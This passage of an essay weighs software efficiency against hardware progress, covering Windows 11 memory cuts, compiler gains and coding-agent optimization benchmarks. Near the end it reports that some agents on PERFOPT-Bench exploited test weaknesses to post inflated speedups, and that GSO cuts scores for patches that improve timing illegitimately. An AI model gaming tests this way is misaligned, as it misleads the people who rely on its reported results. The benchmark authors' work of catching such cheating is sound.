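Windows had plenty of room to cut its memory use. Windows Latest cites past Microsoft statements that a PC with 8 gigabytes of memory used close to 6 before its owner opened any programs, and one with 16 used more than 10. The comparison fits Parkinson's law, but it also shows why memory in use is a poor measure of how much a system needs. Operating systems deliberately fill spare memory with data that programs might soon need, because empty memory does nothing for the user.

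Tom's Guide's *Windows fans mocked MacBook Neo's 8GB RAM* has the same problem. A Windows laptop used nearly four times as much memory as Apple's MacBook Neo for the same tasks, but the Windows laptop had 128 gigabytes and the MacBook had 8.

Microsoft began making changes in the spring. In May, its *Windows quality update* (2026) announced a smaller memory footprint for the Widgets panel of news and weather, and limits on preloading it on PCs with little memory. At the end of July, its *Windows quality* (2026) named memory use on PCs with 8 gigabytes or more as a new priority for the rest of the year and described a more efficient memory allocator, the routine that assigns memory to programs.

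By November, the company had also made several web-based parts of Windows share one browser engine and was rewriting others as ordinary Windows programs, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is eager to prove Windows 11 is just as good* (2026). On PCs with 8 gigabytes of memory or less, Widgets now loads only when someone opens it, the same principle Oberon used for its modules. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft is finally tackling Windows 11's RAM problem*, reports that this frees more than 200 megabytes. Widgets may take longer to open, since Microsoft had loaded it in advance to avoid that wait.

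Some of the published savings are easy to misread. Huculak explains that a 2-gigabyte figure refers to extra active data that Windows can keep in memory instead of moving to slower storage, not to a reduction in memory use. Microsoft also advertised savings of up to 900 megabytes. According to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Memory Savings* (2026), this combines about 360 megabytes from Microsoft 365, the company's office programs, with more than 500 from background services. Someone who doesn't use the office programs would not get the full amount.

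Early users of Windows 11 26H2, the autumn version, reported savings of several gigabytes of RAM. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 26H2 mobilise moins de RAM* (2026) found that the savings were not that large everywhere and that a few hundred megabytes was more realistic.

Cale Hunt made a more controlled comparison for Windows Central's *Is 8GB of RAM finally enough for Windows 11?* (2026). Hunt installed 25H2, a year-old version of Windows, on an Acer laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and ran tests, then upgraded to 26H2 and repeated them with the same drivers and programs. *Windows 11 26H2* (2026), an article on the Japanese software site SoftAntenna, summarizes the results under load. The heavy test had 20 browser tabs open alongside eight other programs.

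| Measurement (gigabytes) | 25H2 | 26H2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle, memory in use | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Idle, committed memory | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Everyday programs, memory in use | about 7 | 6.6 |
| Heavy load, memory in use | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Heavy load, committed memory | 15.2 | 10.4 |

Committed memory is the amount Windows has guaranteed to programs, whether their data is in main memory or on disk. When the laptop was idle, memory in use fell by 23% but committed memory fell by only 6%, so programs were requesting almost as much as before. Under heavy load, both versions nearly filled the 8 gigabytes, so memory in use could not differ much. But committed memory fell by 32%, and the laptop had fewer bursts of disk activity from moving data in and out of memory.

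That drop of 4.8 gigabytes is more than five times the largest saving Microsoft advertised. Some of it may therefore come from differences between runs, such as how much each browser tab had loaded. Hunt tested only one laptop, so we cannot tell how typical the result is.

Hunt measured memory, not speed. The evidence on speed comes from Microsoft, which says 8-gigabyte PCs are up to 20% more responsive than a year earlier and multitasking is up to 40% faster in its laboratory test. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 8GB RAM configurations get a performance boost* (2026) cautioned that others still needed to test these claims. If the claims are right, Microsoft sped up existing PCs in one year by about as much as six to twelve months of processor progress did before 2004. Most users probably gained less, because Microsoft's figures are maximums.

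It is harder to show that the shortage caused the changes. *Microsoft vows to make Windows 11 fly on 8GB RAM* (Morales, 2026) gives the shortage and the return of 8-gigabyte laptops as the likely reasons. But Microsoft's posts in May and July do not mention memory prices, and present the work as part of a wider response to complaints about Windows. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 to soon get improved RAM management* points to competition from the MacBook Neo, which performed well with 8 gigabytes. The explanations overlap, because expensive memory also makes a laptop that runs well with 8 gigabytes more attractive to buyers.

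PC Gamer's *Former Windows boss reveals previous plans to reduce Windows 11's memory* describes an earlier proposal to cut the system's memory and storage use by 20%. Microsoft had apparently not carried it out, so its managers knew about the potential savings before they made them a priority. This fits the idea that companies put off such work while hardware is cheap. But one company's behavior in one year is only modest evidence, especially since Microsoft was also trying to win back dissatisfied users.

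### Which reading survives

As a general description, Wirth's law holds only if it means that software has absorbed part of the hardware gain. At 40% a year, processors became about 24,000 times as fast over thirty years. To cancel that gain, a task that took one second at the start of the period would have to take almost seven hours with the new software on the old machine. In the matrix example, the interpreted Python loops took 385 times as long as the optimized C version on one core. A program that moved from optimized C to Python during those thirty years would therefore still have become about 60 times as fast. Several layers of inefficient software can multiply such losses, but they would have to slow the program by another factor of 60 to cancel the hardware gain.

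The standstill reading fits interactive programs better, since developers often tune them only until they feel acceptable on a typical PC. The Windows recommendations are consistent with this but cannot confirm it.

Wirth's law, read as a claim that software has become slower, holds for some delays, including the time from keypress to screen on many computers. It does not hold for software in general, because unchanged programs sped up almost as much as the hardware did and programmers have repeatedly made existing programs faster.

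## The argument that software must replace Moore's law

When new processors stopped speeding up existing programs automatically in the mid-2000s, computer scientists began to argue that software would have to supply the gains instead. The best-known version of the argument is in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, the 2020 *Science* article that made the matrix multiplication example famous. Two earlier writers made similar forecasts, which are now old enough to check.

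### Two early forecasts

*The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) gave the change its popular name. Herb Sutter, a C++ specialist, listed three ways designers had made processors faster: raising the clock speed, getting more work done per cycle and enlarging the caches. All three helped programs that used a single core, so programmers got a "free lunch" because their existing programs ran faster on each new computer. If the trend up to 2003 had continued, Intel would have been selling 10 GHz processors by early 2005. Sutter put the actual speed at 3.4 GHz, and Intel had just abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz chip.

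Sutter predicted that larger caches would keep helping ordinary programs, but that any other improvements would be small. Anyone who wanted more speed would have to write more efficient code or write concurrent programs, which divide their work into parts that can run at the same time. A program that ran as a single sequence could use at most a hundredth of the capacity of the 100-core chips that Intel was discussing. He also expected more demand for languages suited to fast programs.

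He was right about the hardware. Clock speeds never came near 10 GHz, and each processor in the LineShine supercomputer has 304 cores. Programmers adapted more slowly. C++ got standard support for concurrent programs only in 2011. Dan Luu's *What's worked in Computer Science* (2015) still rated parallelism a "maybe". Concurrency had become much easier to handle, but getting close to a chip's full performance was hardly easier than in 1999. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* (2020) noted that much existing software still assumed a processor could do only one operation at a time. Programmers also kept using slow languages. Python became one of the most popular in the world, partly because it can pass heavy numerical work to compiled libraries such as NumPy.

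In 2008, Larus expected the speed of a single core to improve by 10–15% a year at best. At that rate, speed would increase by a factor of 6 to 12 over the 18 years to 2026, compared with more than 400 at the old rate of 40% a year. If a program could not use additional cores, its developers would have to make room for new features by removing old ones or making them more efficient. Larus concluded that software would probably have to rely on developers' ability to "do more with less".

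That phrase does not appear in the conclusion of the 2009 journal version. Larus wrote there that parallelism could not directly replace faster processors and would push software in new directions, such as cloud services. A server handles many unrelated requests, so each core can work on a different one even if the program for each request is purely sequential. When the number of cores per chip doubles, the provider needs half as many machines for the same work.

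Cloud services did grow, and they let many developers put off making their software more efficient. That work came later, and only at some companies. Meta, which pays for its own servers, now has a large efficiency program, and Microsoft made reducing memory use on 8-gigabyte PCs a priority only in 2026. Larus also named machine learning among the computations heavy enough to make good use of parallel chips, and it has since become the most important of them.

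### The argument in four premises

Sutter's conclusion reached US science policy with the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), which expected future growth to come from parallel software on parallel hardware. Leiserson and colleagues made a broader case. They call semiconductor physics and chip manufacturing the "Bottom" of computing, and software, algorithms and hardware design the "Top". The title of their article reverses that of a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", which foresaw miniaturization. Their argument has four premises:

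- Miniaturization is running out as a way to make computers faster.
- People will continue to want more computing performance.
- Software, algorithms and hardware design have large unused gains.
- Engineers can capture enough of those gains at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, future performance growth will have to come mainly from the Top. This is a weaker conclusion than "software must replace Moore's law", because better chip designs could supply much of the growth. In the IEEE Spectrum guest post *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore's Law*, three of the article's authors, Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson, put more weight on software and call performance engineering the most practical option for most companies.

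### Hardware gains up to 2026

The obvious objection to the premise about miniaturization is that AI chips have improved very quickly. *Chip performance per dollar*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, covers 24 kinds of chip. The average dollar spent on them bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 40% a year under Moore's law. Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as progress.

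The growth was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The average matches the rate since 2016. Blackwell's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did that year and has about 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, or growth of 49% a year over nine years.

These gains count against the premise only if they came from smaller transistors, and most of them probably did not. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a 5,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2024 in the peak speed at which a single NVIDIA chip can run neural networks. The last column below applies the definitions in the *Science* article.

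| Source of the gain | Factor | Top or Bottom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter numbers (from 32 bits to 4) | 32 | Top |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | Top |
| Sparsity (skipping some of a model's numbers) | 2 | Top |
| Better manufacturing (from 28 nanometers to 4) | 3 | Bottom |
| Larger chip area | 2 | Unclear |

The factors multiply to 4,800. Leiserson and colleagues mention lower precision for machine learning as a benefit of specialized hardware, so they would count the largest factor as a gain at the Top. The instructions are another form of specialization. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes 30 picojoules of energy, while a 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5, so the overhead is 20 times the useful work. An instruction that multiplies small blocks of numbers uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, and Dally puts its overhead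 at 22%.

Packaging, the way manufacturers connect pieces of silicon, is harder to classify. NVIDIA's B200 joins two of the largest dies that can be manufactured so that they work as one chip. According to Mytton, the *Science* article lists 3D stacking, which stacks layers of circuits, among the technologies at the Bottom. The B200's packaging might therefore belong there too under the article's classification.

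Manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3 in twelve years, while doubling every two years would have given 64. Dally's breakdown probably understates manufacturing's importance, because smaller transistors also made room for the circuits behind the other gains, but it still supports the premise. Dally (2019), in *The Future of Computing*, had already said that Moore's law was dead, while predicting that specialized chips would keep improving. In June 2026, he still credited the 5,000-fold gain mostly to chip design, according to a summary of his talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

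The same evidence makes it harder to claim that software in particular must replace Moore's law. A company that runs neural networks has been able to get large gains by buying newer chips, but few other programs can use what makes those chips faster. 4-bit arithmetic doesn't speed up sorting customer records, and an online store has little use for instructions that multiply matrices. Even for neural networks, the 5,000-fold gain shrinks to about 630-fold if we adjust for the length of the numbers as Epoch AI does. Both figures describe peak performance, and programmers usually have to change their software to get near it, for example by converting a program written for 32-bit numbers to use 4-bit ones.

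Power consumption has risen too. Dally reports that energy efficiency improved 1,250-fold while speed improved 5,000-fold, so the newest chip needs about four times the power of the oldest. *Modular Chiplet Opportunities for HPC* (Shalf, 2024) lists the power consumption of NVIDIA's H100 as 700 watts and that of one of its successors as a projected 1,400. Rahman found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). If performance continues to grow faster than efficiency, heat could limit these chips as it limited clock speeds in the 2000s.

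### Demand for computing

The evidence for continuing demand is strong, at least in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Each year, chips deliver 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar as the year before, so developers would have to multiply their spending by about 3.4 annually to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year.

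One could reply that companies do not need faster software if they can meet demand by spending more. Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson compare computing to aviation. Planes went from 50 kilometers per hour in 1903 to about 1,000 in the 1960s, then stopped getting faster because higher speeds wasted too much energy. But airlines later carried far more passengers by flying more planes. Companies can likewise buy more chips for any task they can split across several chips.

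Spending on training runs cannot keep growing at the present rate for long. If spending on a $100 million run grew 3.4-fold each year, it would reach about $45 billion after five years. A company facing that bill would have a strong reason to look for savings in software.

It's less clear how much people want faster computers for other purposes. In 2008, many already thought their computers were fast enough for common programs, although Larus attributed this largely to slow memory and disks, which kept people from noticing faster processors. Demand is growing fastest in AI, where chips are improving quickly and companies already pay experts to tune their kernels, but this doesn't show that anyone will pay to speed up other software, such as an accounting program.

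### How much lost speed people would want back

Many programs have headroom, but some of the speed they lost went to things people wanted. Larus's 2009 article describes the Windows print spooler, which manages documents waiting for the printer. Its design was still similar to the one in Windows 95, so Microsoft developer Oliver Foehr analyzed why it had not become 50 times faster. New code, mostly for security and notifications, had slowed it by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and more elaborate printer drivers had slowed it by another factor of 2. The image of a page had also grown from 1 megabyte to 96, because printers had moved from 300 dots per inch in black and white to 600 in full color.

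A performance engineer might undo part of the slowdown caused by the new code, but most of the additional data is there because people wanted color and sharper text. Larus found something similar in another test with "Hello World" programs. In C++, showing the words in a pop-up window took about 21 times as much computation as printing them in a text window. The text version took only 1.5 times as much computation in C#, a higher-level language, as in C++.

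In IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson describe a kind of waste that gives users nothing in return. Programmers often solve a problem by adapting code written for a different one, which computer scientists call reduction. For example, someone who needs a program that understands a spoken "yes" or "no" might take one that recognizes thousands of words and ignore all its other answers. If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, a program with twenty layers of them has an efficiency of:

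0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115

Such a program is about 87 times slower than it could be, which the paper rounds to 100. The calculation is hypothetical, and its result depends heavily on the number of layers. With six, the program is only 3.8 times slower. The date conversion in IBM's brokerage benchmark shows that programmers do build up layers like this, but it doesn't show how much time each layer adds.

The *Science* article illustrates algorithmic progress with the maximum-flow problem, which involves finding how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Since the late 1970s, better algorithms have reduced the time needed to solve it by nearly as much as better hardware has. Mytton questions how many published algorithms reach the applications that most programmers write. Leiserson and colleagues also acknowledge that progress on any one problem comes irregularly and eventually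 slows. They expect the largest gains in new fields such as machine learning and from better models of modern hardware.

### The cost of capturing it

Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson accept that performance engineering is riskier than relying on Moore's law. Too few programmers are trained in it, and organizations are slow to change how they work. A company may also have to pay for a lot of programming before it knows how much faster its program will be.

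The MIT CSAIL statement adds that speedups may be dramatic at first and then become smaller and much harder to achieve. The matrix multiplication series partly followed this pattern. The easy early steps gave a 385-fold speedup, while the laborious last step gave only a 1.8-fold speedup.

Mytton suggests that many programmers will rent a few powerful cloud machines for several hours instead of optimizing their code. This is often the better choice for a calculation that someone runs once. It is much less attractive for a service that runs all day, because the company pays for the extra machines every day but pays for most of the optimization only once. Coding agents could also make optimization worthwhile more often by making the programming cheaper.

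Leiserson and colleagues therefore expect the gains at the Top to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Engineers will speed up a program when they happen to find an opportunity, and some programs will gain far more than others. This is a major concession, because nobody will be able to plan for a fixed improvement every two years. A phone maker in 1995, by contrast, could design a product for chips that did not exist yet because it knew roughly how fast they would be.

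### One-time gains and yearly growth

Economists distinguish between a stock, an amount that exists at a particular time, and a flow, an amount that arrives over a period. Moore's law provided a flow of improvements. Headroom is a stock, and each speedup uses up some of it. We can convert a speedup into the time Moore's law would have taken to provide it, at one doubling every two years:

years = 2 × log₂(speedup)

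| Speedup | Example | Equivalent time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.03 | Meta's new scheduler | 1 month |
| 3 | Kernels that already use all cores and vector instructions | 3.2 years |
| 10 | Spin simulation | 6.6 years |
| 24 | Average kernel in plain C or C++ | 9.2 years |
| 1,000 | Ten doublings | 20 years |
| 53,292 | Matrix multiplication, from Python | 31 years |

In the IEEE Spectrum post, Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson also equate twenty years of Moore's law with a factor of about 1,000. A team that makes its program 1,000 times as fast gets that progress immediately, but it can do so only once for that program on that machine, whereas Moore's law could provide another doubling two years later. After the matrix program became 53,292 times as fast, it had a headroom of only 2.4, or about two and a half more years at the old pace.

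Moore's law also helped almost every program at the same time. One new chip design could speed up millions of programs, including those whose authors had retired. Performance engineers have to improve programs one at a time, except when they work on a library or compiler that many people use.

A one-time gain is still valuable because it saves machine time every year. A company that makes its main program ten times as fast also stays ahead of the pace of Moore's law for more than six years, which may be long enough for a new hardware technology to mature.

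Faster hardware can also create new headroom, as the newer MIT server did, and programmers create more whenever they write inefficient code. But removing new waste as quickly as programmers add it only keeps performance constant. To match Moore's law through software alone, a company would need to speed up its whole system by 41% each year, which takes about twelve successive improvements the size of Meta's scheduler change. Meta might manage this for a while on some of its services, but most software companies do not have enough performance engineers to do it for even one year.

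### Why big components should gain most

Leiserson and colleagues expect these improvements to be easier to make within what they call big system components. A big component is reusable software, typically with more than a million lines of code, or hardware of similar complexity. A browser engine or an operating system would usually qualify. Gains at the Top increasingly require changes at several levels at once. For example, 4-bit arithmetic is useful only if chip designers build the circuits, library authors write kernels for them, and researchers find ways to keep neural networks accurate with such short numbers.

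A single owner can change the boundaries between these levels. Modular software depends on fixed agreements about what each part accepts and returns, so that programmers can change one part without breaking the others. These agreements can also make a program do unnecessary work, as in the brokerage benchmark's date conversion. If one company had controlled the message format, the library and the application, its engineers could have sent the date as a count of milliseconds.

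A single owner can also pool costs and benefits. Suppose a new data layout would cost a storage team $200,000 in programming time and save it nothing, but would save a search team $500,000 a year. A company that employs both teams should make the change. If the teams belong to different companies, the storage company has no reason to do the work unless the search company pays for it. If the savings were spread across hundreds of customers, arranging those payments could cost more than the change.

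Google's TPU AI chips seem to fit this pattern, since Google builds them mainly for its own programs. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v6e provides 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, compared with an average of 1.4 trillion for all AI chips sold in late 2025. However, Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin. Some of the difference therefore comes from how the chips are priced, and we can't tell how much comes from designing hardware and software together.

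Microsoft controls all of Windows, but it put off reducing its memory use while PC buyers paid for the memory. The argument for big components is therefore most convincing when one owner both controls the software and pays for the computing, as Google and Meta do in their data centers. Smaller companies are more likely to benefit indirectly, by renting those companies' services or building on software that a larger company has already optimized.

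## Closing the gap automatically, from compilers to coding agents

Few companies employ enough performance engineers to keep speeding up their programs by hand. Automatic tools could help, because anyone could run them on any program. Compilers are the oldest such tools. Coding agents, language models that can edit files and run commands, can make changes that compilers cannot.

### Proebsting's law

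In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a counterpart to Moore's law in which better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. Larus puts this at 4% a year, a tenth of the rate at which processors were improving.

Proebsting estimated the contribution of optimizing compilers as the ratio of a program's running time without optimization to its running time with it. He assumed a ratio of about 4, or two doublings in speed, and about 36 years of compiler research, which gives one doubling every 18 years.

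Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the experiment on the SPEC95 benchmark programs. Optimization made the eight integer programs 3.3 times as fast on average (range 2.4 to 5.0) and the nine floating-point programs, which do mostly scientific calculations, 8.1 times as fast (range 3.5 to 17.3). Averaged over the years since 1955, when research on optimizing compilers began, these gains are just under 3% a year for integer programs and just under 5% for floating-point ones.

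These rates are rough. Scott's C compiler still improved the code a little with optimization turned off, which makes the gain look smaller than it was. The unoptimized and optimized floating-point programs came from different compilers, so part of the 8.1 ratio may come from other differences between those compilers. A single ratio also doesn't show when the progress happened. If most of it came in the first two decades, someone who upgraded a compiler in 2001 would have gained less than 4% a year.

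Proebsting concluded that programming language researchers might do better to work on something else, and suggested that "programmer productivity is a more fruitful arena" (quoted in *On Proebsting's Law*, a 2022 blog post with the same title as Scott's report). Scott's report includes a reply from the computer scientist Bill Pugh, who argued that nobody would give up a free 3.3x speedup, and that optimization can itself make programmers more productive by making high-level languages fast enough to use. Just-in-time compilers later did this for JavaScript.

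### What a compiler may not change

A compiler has to preserve a program's behavior for every possible input, even those nobody will ever use. Suppose a loop adds each number in list B to the matching number in list A. A vector instruction could do four additions at once, but only if the lists do not overlap in memory. If they do, the first addition might change a number that the second one needs. A programmer usually knows that the lists are separate, but a compiler often cannot prove it and has to add a check or leave the loop alone. Larus mentions that growing use of pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) made the newer SPEC programs harder to optimize for much the same reason.

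Data layout is even harder to change. Storing all the x coordinates of a set of bodies together would help vectorization, but compilers usually process a program one source file at a time, and code in another file may rely on each body's x, y and z being side by side. Saved data files may also use the old layout.

Even turning on newer processor instructions can change a program's results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerate Bench* that when a coding agent compiled SIESTA, a program that simulates materials, for the exact processor it was running on, 662 of the 868 output values changed. The cause was an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, which rounds once instead of twice.

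*KernelShift* (2026) gives an idea of how much speed compilers still fail to deliver. On Amazon's Graviton3 server chip, expert-written kernels ran 2.1 to 28 times as fast as plain loops that did the same jobs and were compiled with full optimization and automatic vectorization. The speedup depended on which of four collections the kernels came from.

### Replacing proof with testing

Researchers had tried other kinds of automatic optimization long before coding agents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Benchmarks for Automated Improvement of Software's Non-Functional Properties* (Blot and Petke, 2022) covers 386 papers on making existing software faster, smaller or more power-efficient. Just over half used static methods, which choose changes by analyzing the program. About a third used search, in which a tool generates many variants of the program, runs them and keeps the best. Only 40% of the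 papers used a standard set of benchmark programs, so their results are hard to compare.

Coding agents also search for faster code, but a language model proposes the changes. An agent first runs a profiler to find where the program spends its time. It then rewrites part of the code, rebuilds the program, compares its output with the original's, and times both versions. If the new version is correct and faster, the agent usually keeps it and looks for the next bottleneck.

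One task in *Accelerate Bench* is to speed up SU2, a program that simulates the flow of air around a wing section. An agent may edit the solver, the libraries and the compiler settings. Whenever the agent requests a test, the system rebuilds the program and checks that it completes all 250 simulation steps and produces the right flow fields. A separate program scores the final version at air speeds and wing angles that the agent has not seen.

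Progress in this loop is uneven. Liu and colleagues compared 70 pairs of successive correct versions from the same runs. The later version was faster than the earlier one in 36 pairs, but it was the fastest so far in only 26.

An agent that works this way can change a data layout or replace an algorithm because it does not have to prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one. This gives a weaker guarantee, since tests cover only some inputs and a faster program may pass them all but still fail on others.

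### PERFOPT-Bench

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, built twelve tasks around four families of bottleneck:

- build settings, such as missing compiler flags
- arithmetic that does not use vector instructions
- poor use of memory and caches
- missing parallelism, or overhead from deciding at run time which routine to call

Each task is a working C program, typically about 15,000 lines long. A language model adapted open-source code and inserted bottlenecks into it. Another model wrote a faster version to check that a speedup was possible. The researchers' system then made the tasks harder until a test agent could solve about 45% of them. This left about 28 tasks, from which a human expert chose the final twelve.

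Cui and colleagues gave the agents the slow program and a description of the problem, but not the faster version, the target speedup or the hidden correctness tests. They ran seven combinations of a model and a framework, the software that lets the model use tools. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. For each task, the table shows the lowest, median and highest speedup over the slow program.

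| Task | Lowest | Median | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build settings | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Math routines | 2.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Data engine, first task | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Image processing | 3.5 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Data engine, second task | 3.0 | 12.7 | 23.2 |
| Query engine | 2.9 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| Index scanner | 5.9 | 10.7 | 21.1 |
| Machine-learning runtime | 5.0 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Climate model | 6.7 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
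| Sparse solver | 0.99 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Text processor | 1.0 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Graph traversal | 10.9 | 13.5 | 15.9 |

Across the 81 valid results, the median speedup is about 11x. This shows that agents can find and remove severe bottlenecks in unfamiliar programs without an expert's help. It is weak evidence of how much faster agents could make ordinary software, because the researchers had deliberately slowed these programs down.

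No combination was best on more than four tasks, and the average speedups can be misleading. GLM-5.1 had the highest average, 9.9, but was not the best on any task. It had no valid result on the build-settings task or the first data-engine task, where every other agent achieved little speedup. Without those two tasks, GPT-5.5 in the OpenCode framework would average 13.7 instead of 9.2.

Cui and colleagues also conclude that the framework matters. On the text processor, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved a speedup of 23.5 in OpenCode but only 1.04 in Claude Code. However, each combination of model and framework attempted each task only once, so much of this difference could be luck. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) reports how much results vary when the same agent repeats a task. Based on its figures, two runs would typically differ by a factor of about 1.8 for one small model and 4.7 for another.

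Some of the original results were far higher than those in the table, including one speedup of 493×. Several of these programs had exploited weaknesses in the tests instead of doing the task faster. Cui and colleagues discarded those results and reran the affected tasks under stricter rules. Flaws in tests or timing have also inflated some reported speedups on other benchmarks.

The agents also stopped too early. In a small follow-up on two tasks, an agent summarized its work, and a new session then started from the modified program. The second session made the program faster in all eight trials, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. Extra time alone might explain these gains, but the first session had still left some headroom.

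### Whole scientific programs

The 32 tasks in *Accelerate Bench* come from student supercomputing competitions, and their programs are closer to what scientists use. The benchmark times the entire calculation, so by Amdahl's law a much faster kernel may hardly affect the score. Liu and colleagues gave each of 16 agents eight hours per task. Of the 512 final programs, 472 were correct.

Speedups over the supplied programs were much smaller than in *PERFOPT-Bench*. The median agent averaged 2.2 times the original speed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 3.9 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 3.8, while the other fourteen agents averaged between 1.8 and 2.5. Results were similar on AlgoTune (2025), a benchmark of more than a hundred common mathematical and computing functions, where GPT-5.2 averaged 2.05 times the speed of the reference versions, with outputs checked on inputs it had not seen.

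The scientific programs may have had less headroom to begin with, since some had been tuned for years. Agents also missed some easy gains. One submission for GROMACS, which simulates molecules, ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline speed depending only on the build and runtime settings. Yet in a separate analysis of five agents, only 40 of 476 final programs included changes to the compiler or build settings. The fluid simulator Palabos took 11 minutes when it started a thread for each of the 192 processors it detected, but 1.5 seconds with four threads.

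Optimizations also depend on one another. In a program that simulates quantum circuits, one agent delayed loading large libraries until the program needed them. By itself, this made the program only 1.01 times as fast, because the program always needed them. After a second change sent more circuits to a simulator that did not need the libraries, delaying their loading made the program about 6.4 times as fast. An agent that tests changes one at a time and discards those that do not help could easily miss such a combination.

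### Matching human programmers

Two benchmarks compare agents with programmers who optimized the same code. GSO contains 102 optimizations from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *GSO*, an agent gets the code from before the programmer's change and succeeds if it passes correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the programmer's speedup. When GSO launched in 2025, the best agent succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44% and GPT-5.5 at 40%, and the median of its 21 entries is 15%. More capable models have come out since.

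SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks and gives partial credit by dividing the agent's speedup on each task by the programmer's. A ratio of 1 means the agent's version is as fast as the programmer's. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the published results of models that had attempted both benchmarks by the end of April. The programmers' versions typically ran a little over twice as fast as the original code.

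| Model | GSO success rate | SWE-fficiency score | Median SWE-fficiency ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 0.155 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 0.148 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 0.225 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 0.102 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 0.157 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 0.031 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.155 seems to mean that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved about a sixth of the programmers' speedup, but on the median task it did slightly better than they did. The difference comes from the formula, a harmonic mean:

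score = number of tasks ÷ sum of (1 ÷ ratio)

The benchmark treats any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. An agent that matched the programmer on 497 tasks and failed badly on one would score 498 ÷ (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. For the models that Chen and colleagues compared, the ten worst tasks determined between 59% and 83% of the score. The score is a poor measure of how often agents find a good optimization, though it could suit a company that cannot tolerate occasional disasters.

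The programmers' speedups are not always reliable either. Chen and colleagues timed them again on four kinds of cloud computer, three times on each. In GSO, 39 of the 102 optimizations met the benchmark's own standards every time, as did 411 of the 498 in SWE-fficiency. In a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 did so. Its typical human optimization changed running time by only 0.03%, too little to distinguish from random variation.

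At least one of ten published agents matched or beat the programmer on 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency optimizations that held up. This measure is generous because it takes the best of ten attempts. The result suggests that a company willing to run several agents and keep the fastest correct result could do much of this work without a specialist.

The success rates may be somewhat too high, though. GSO's leaderboard now has a second column of scores, which are reduced for models whose patches improve the timing illegitimately.

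### Kernels and AI systems

KernelBench tests whether models can write GPU kernels that run faster than PyTorch's standard ones. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports that even leading models at first managed this on fewer than 20% of tasks, but did much better when they could see the results of running and profiling their code.

By late 2026, agents could beat some expert kernels, and they did best where the experts had left the most headroom. In the *KernelShift* tests on the Graviton3 chip, every agent improved on the compiler's version, with average speedups between 2.4 and 19.8 times. Expert kernels from ncnn and llama.cpp, two programs for running neural networks, reached only 7–8% of the speed that the chip allowed, and the leading agents reached two to three times that. Expert kernels in a third collection, KleidiAI, reached 43% of the limit, and no agent matched them.

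Complete AI systems have been harder to improve. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) gives agents existing software for training and running models and measures how much they speed it up. Agents failed to achieve a clear improvement in 44 cases, of which 35 were gains of 10% or less and nine counted as zero. One of those nine had raised throughput by 25%, but the trained model failed a quality check.

AI companies run similar tests on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company no longer runs its older automated AI research tasks, because recent models had beaten the highest human baselines on many of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 on a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, although METR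 thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks.

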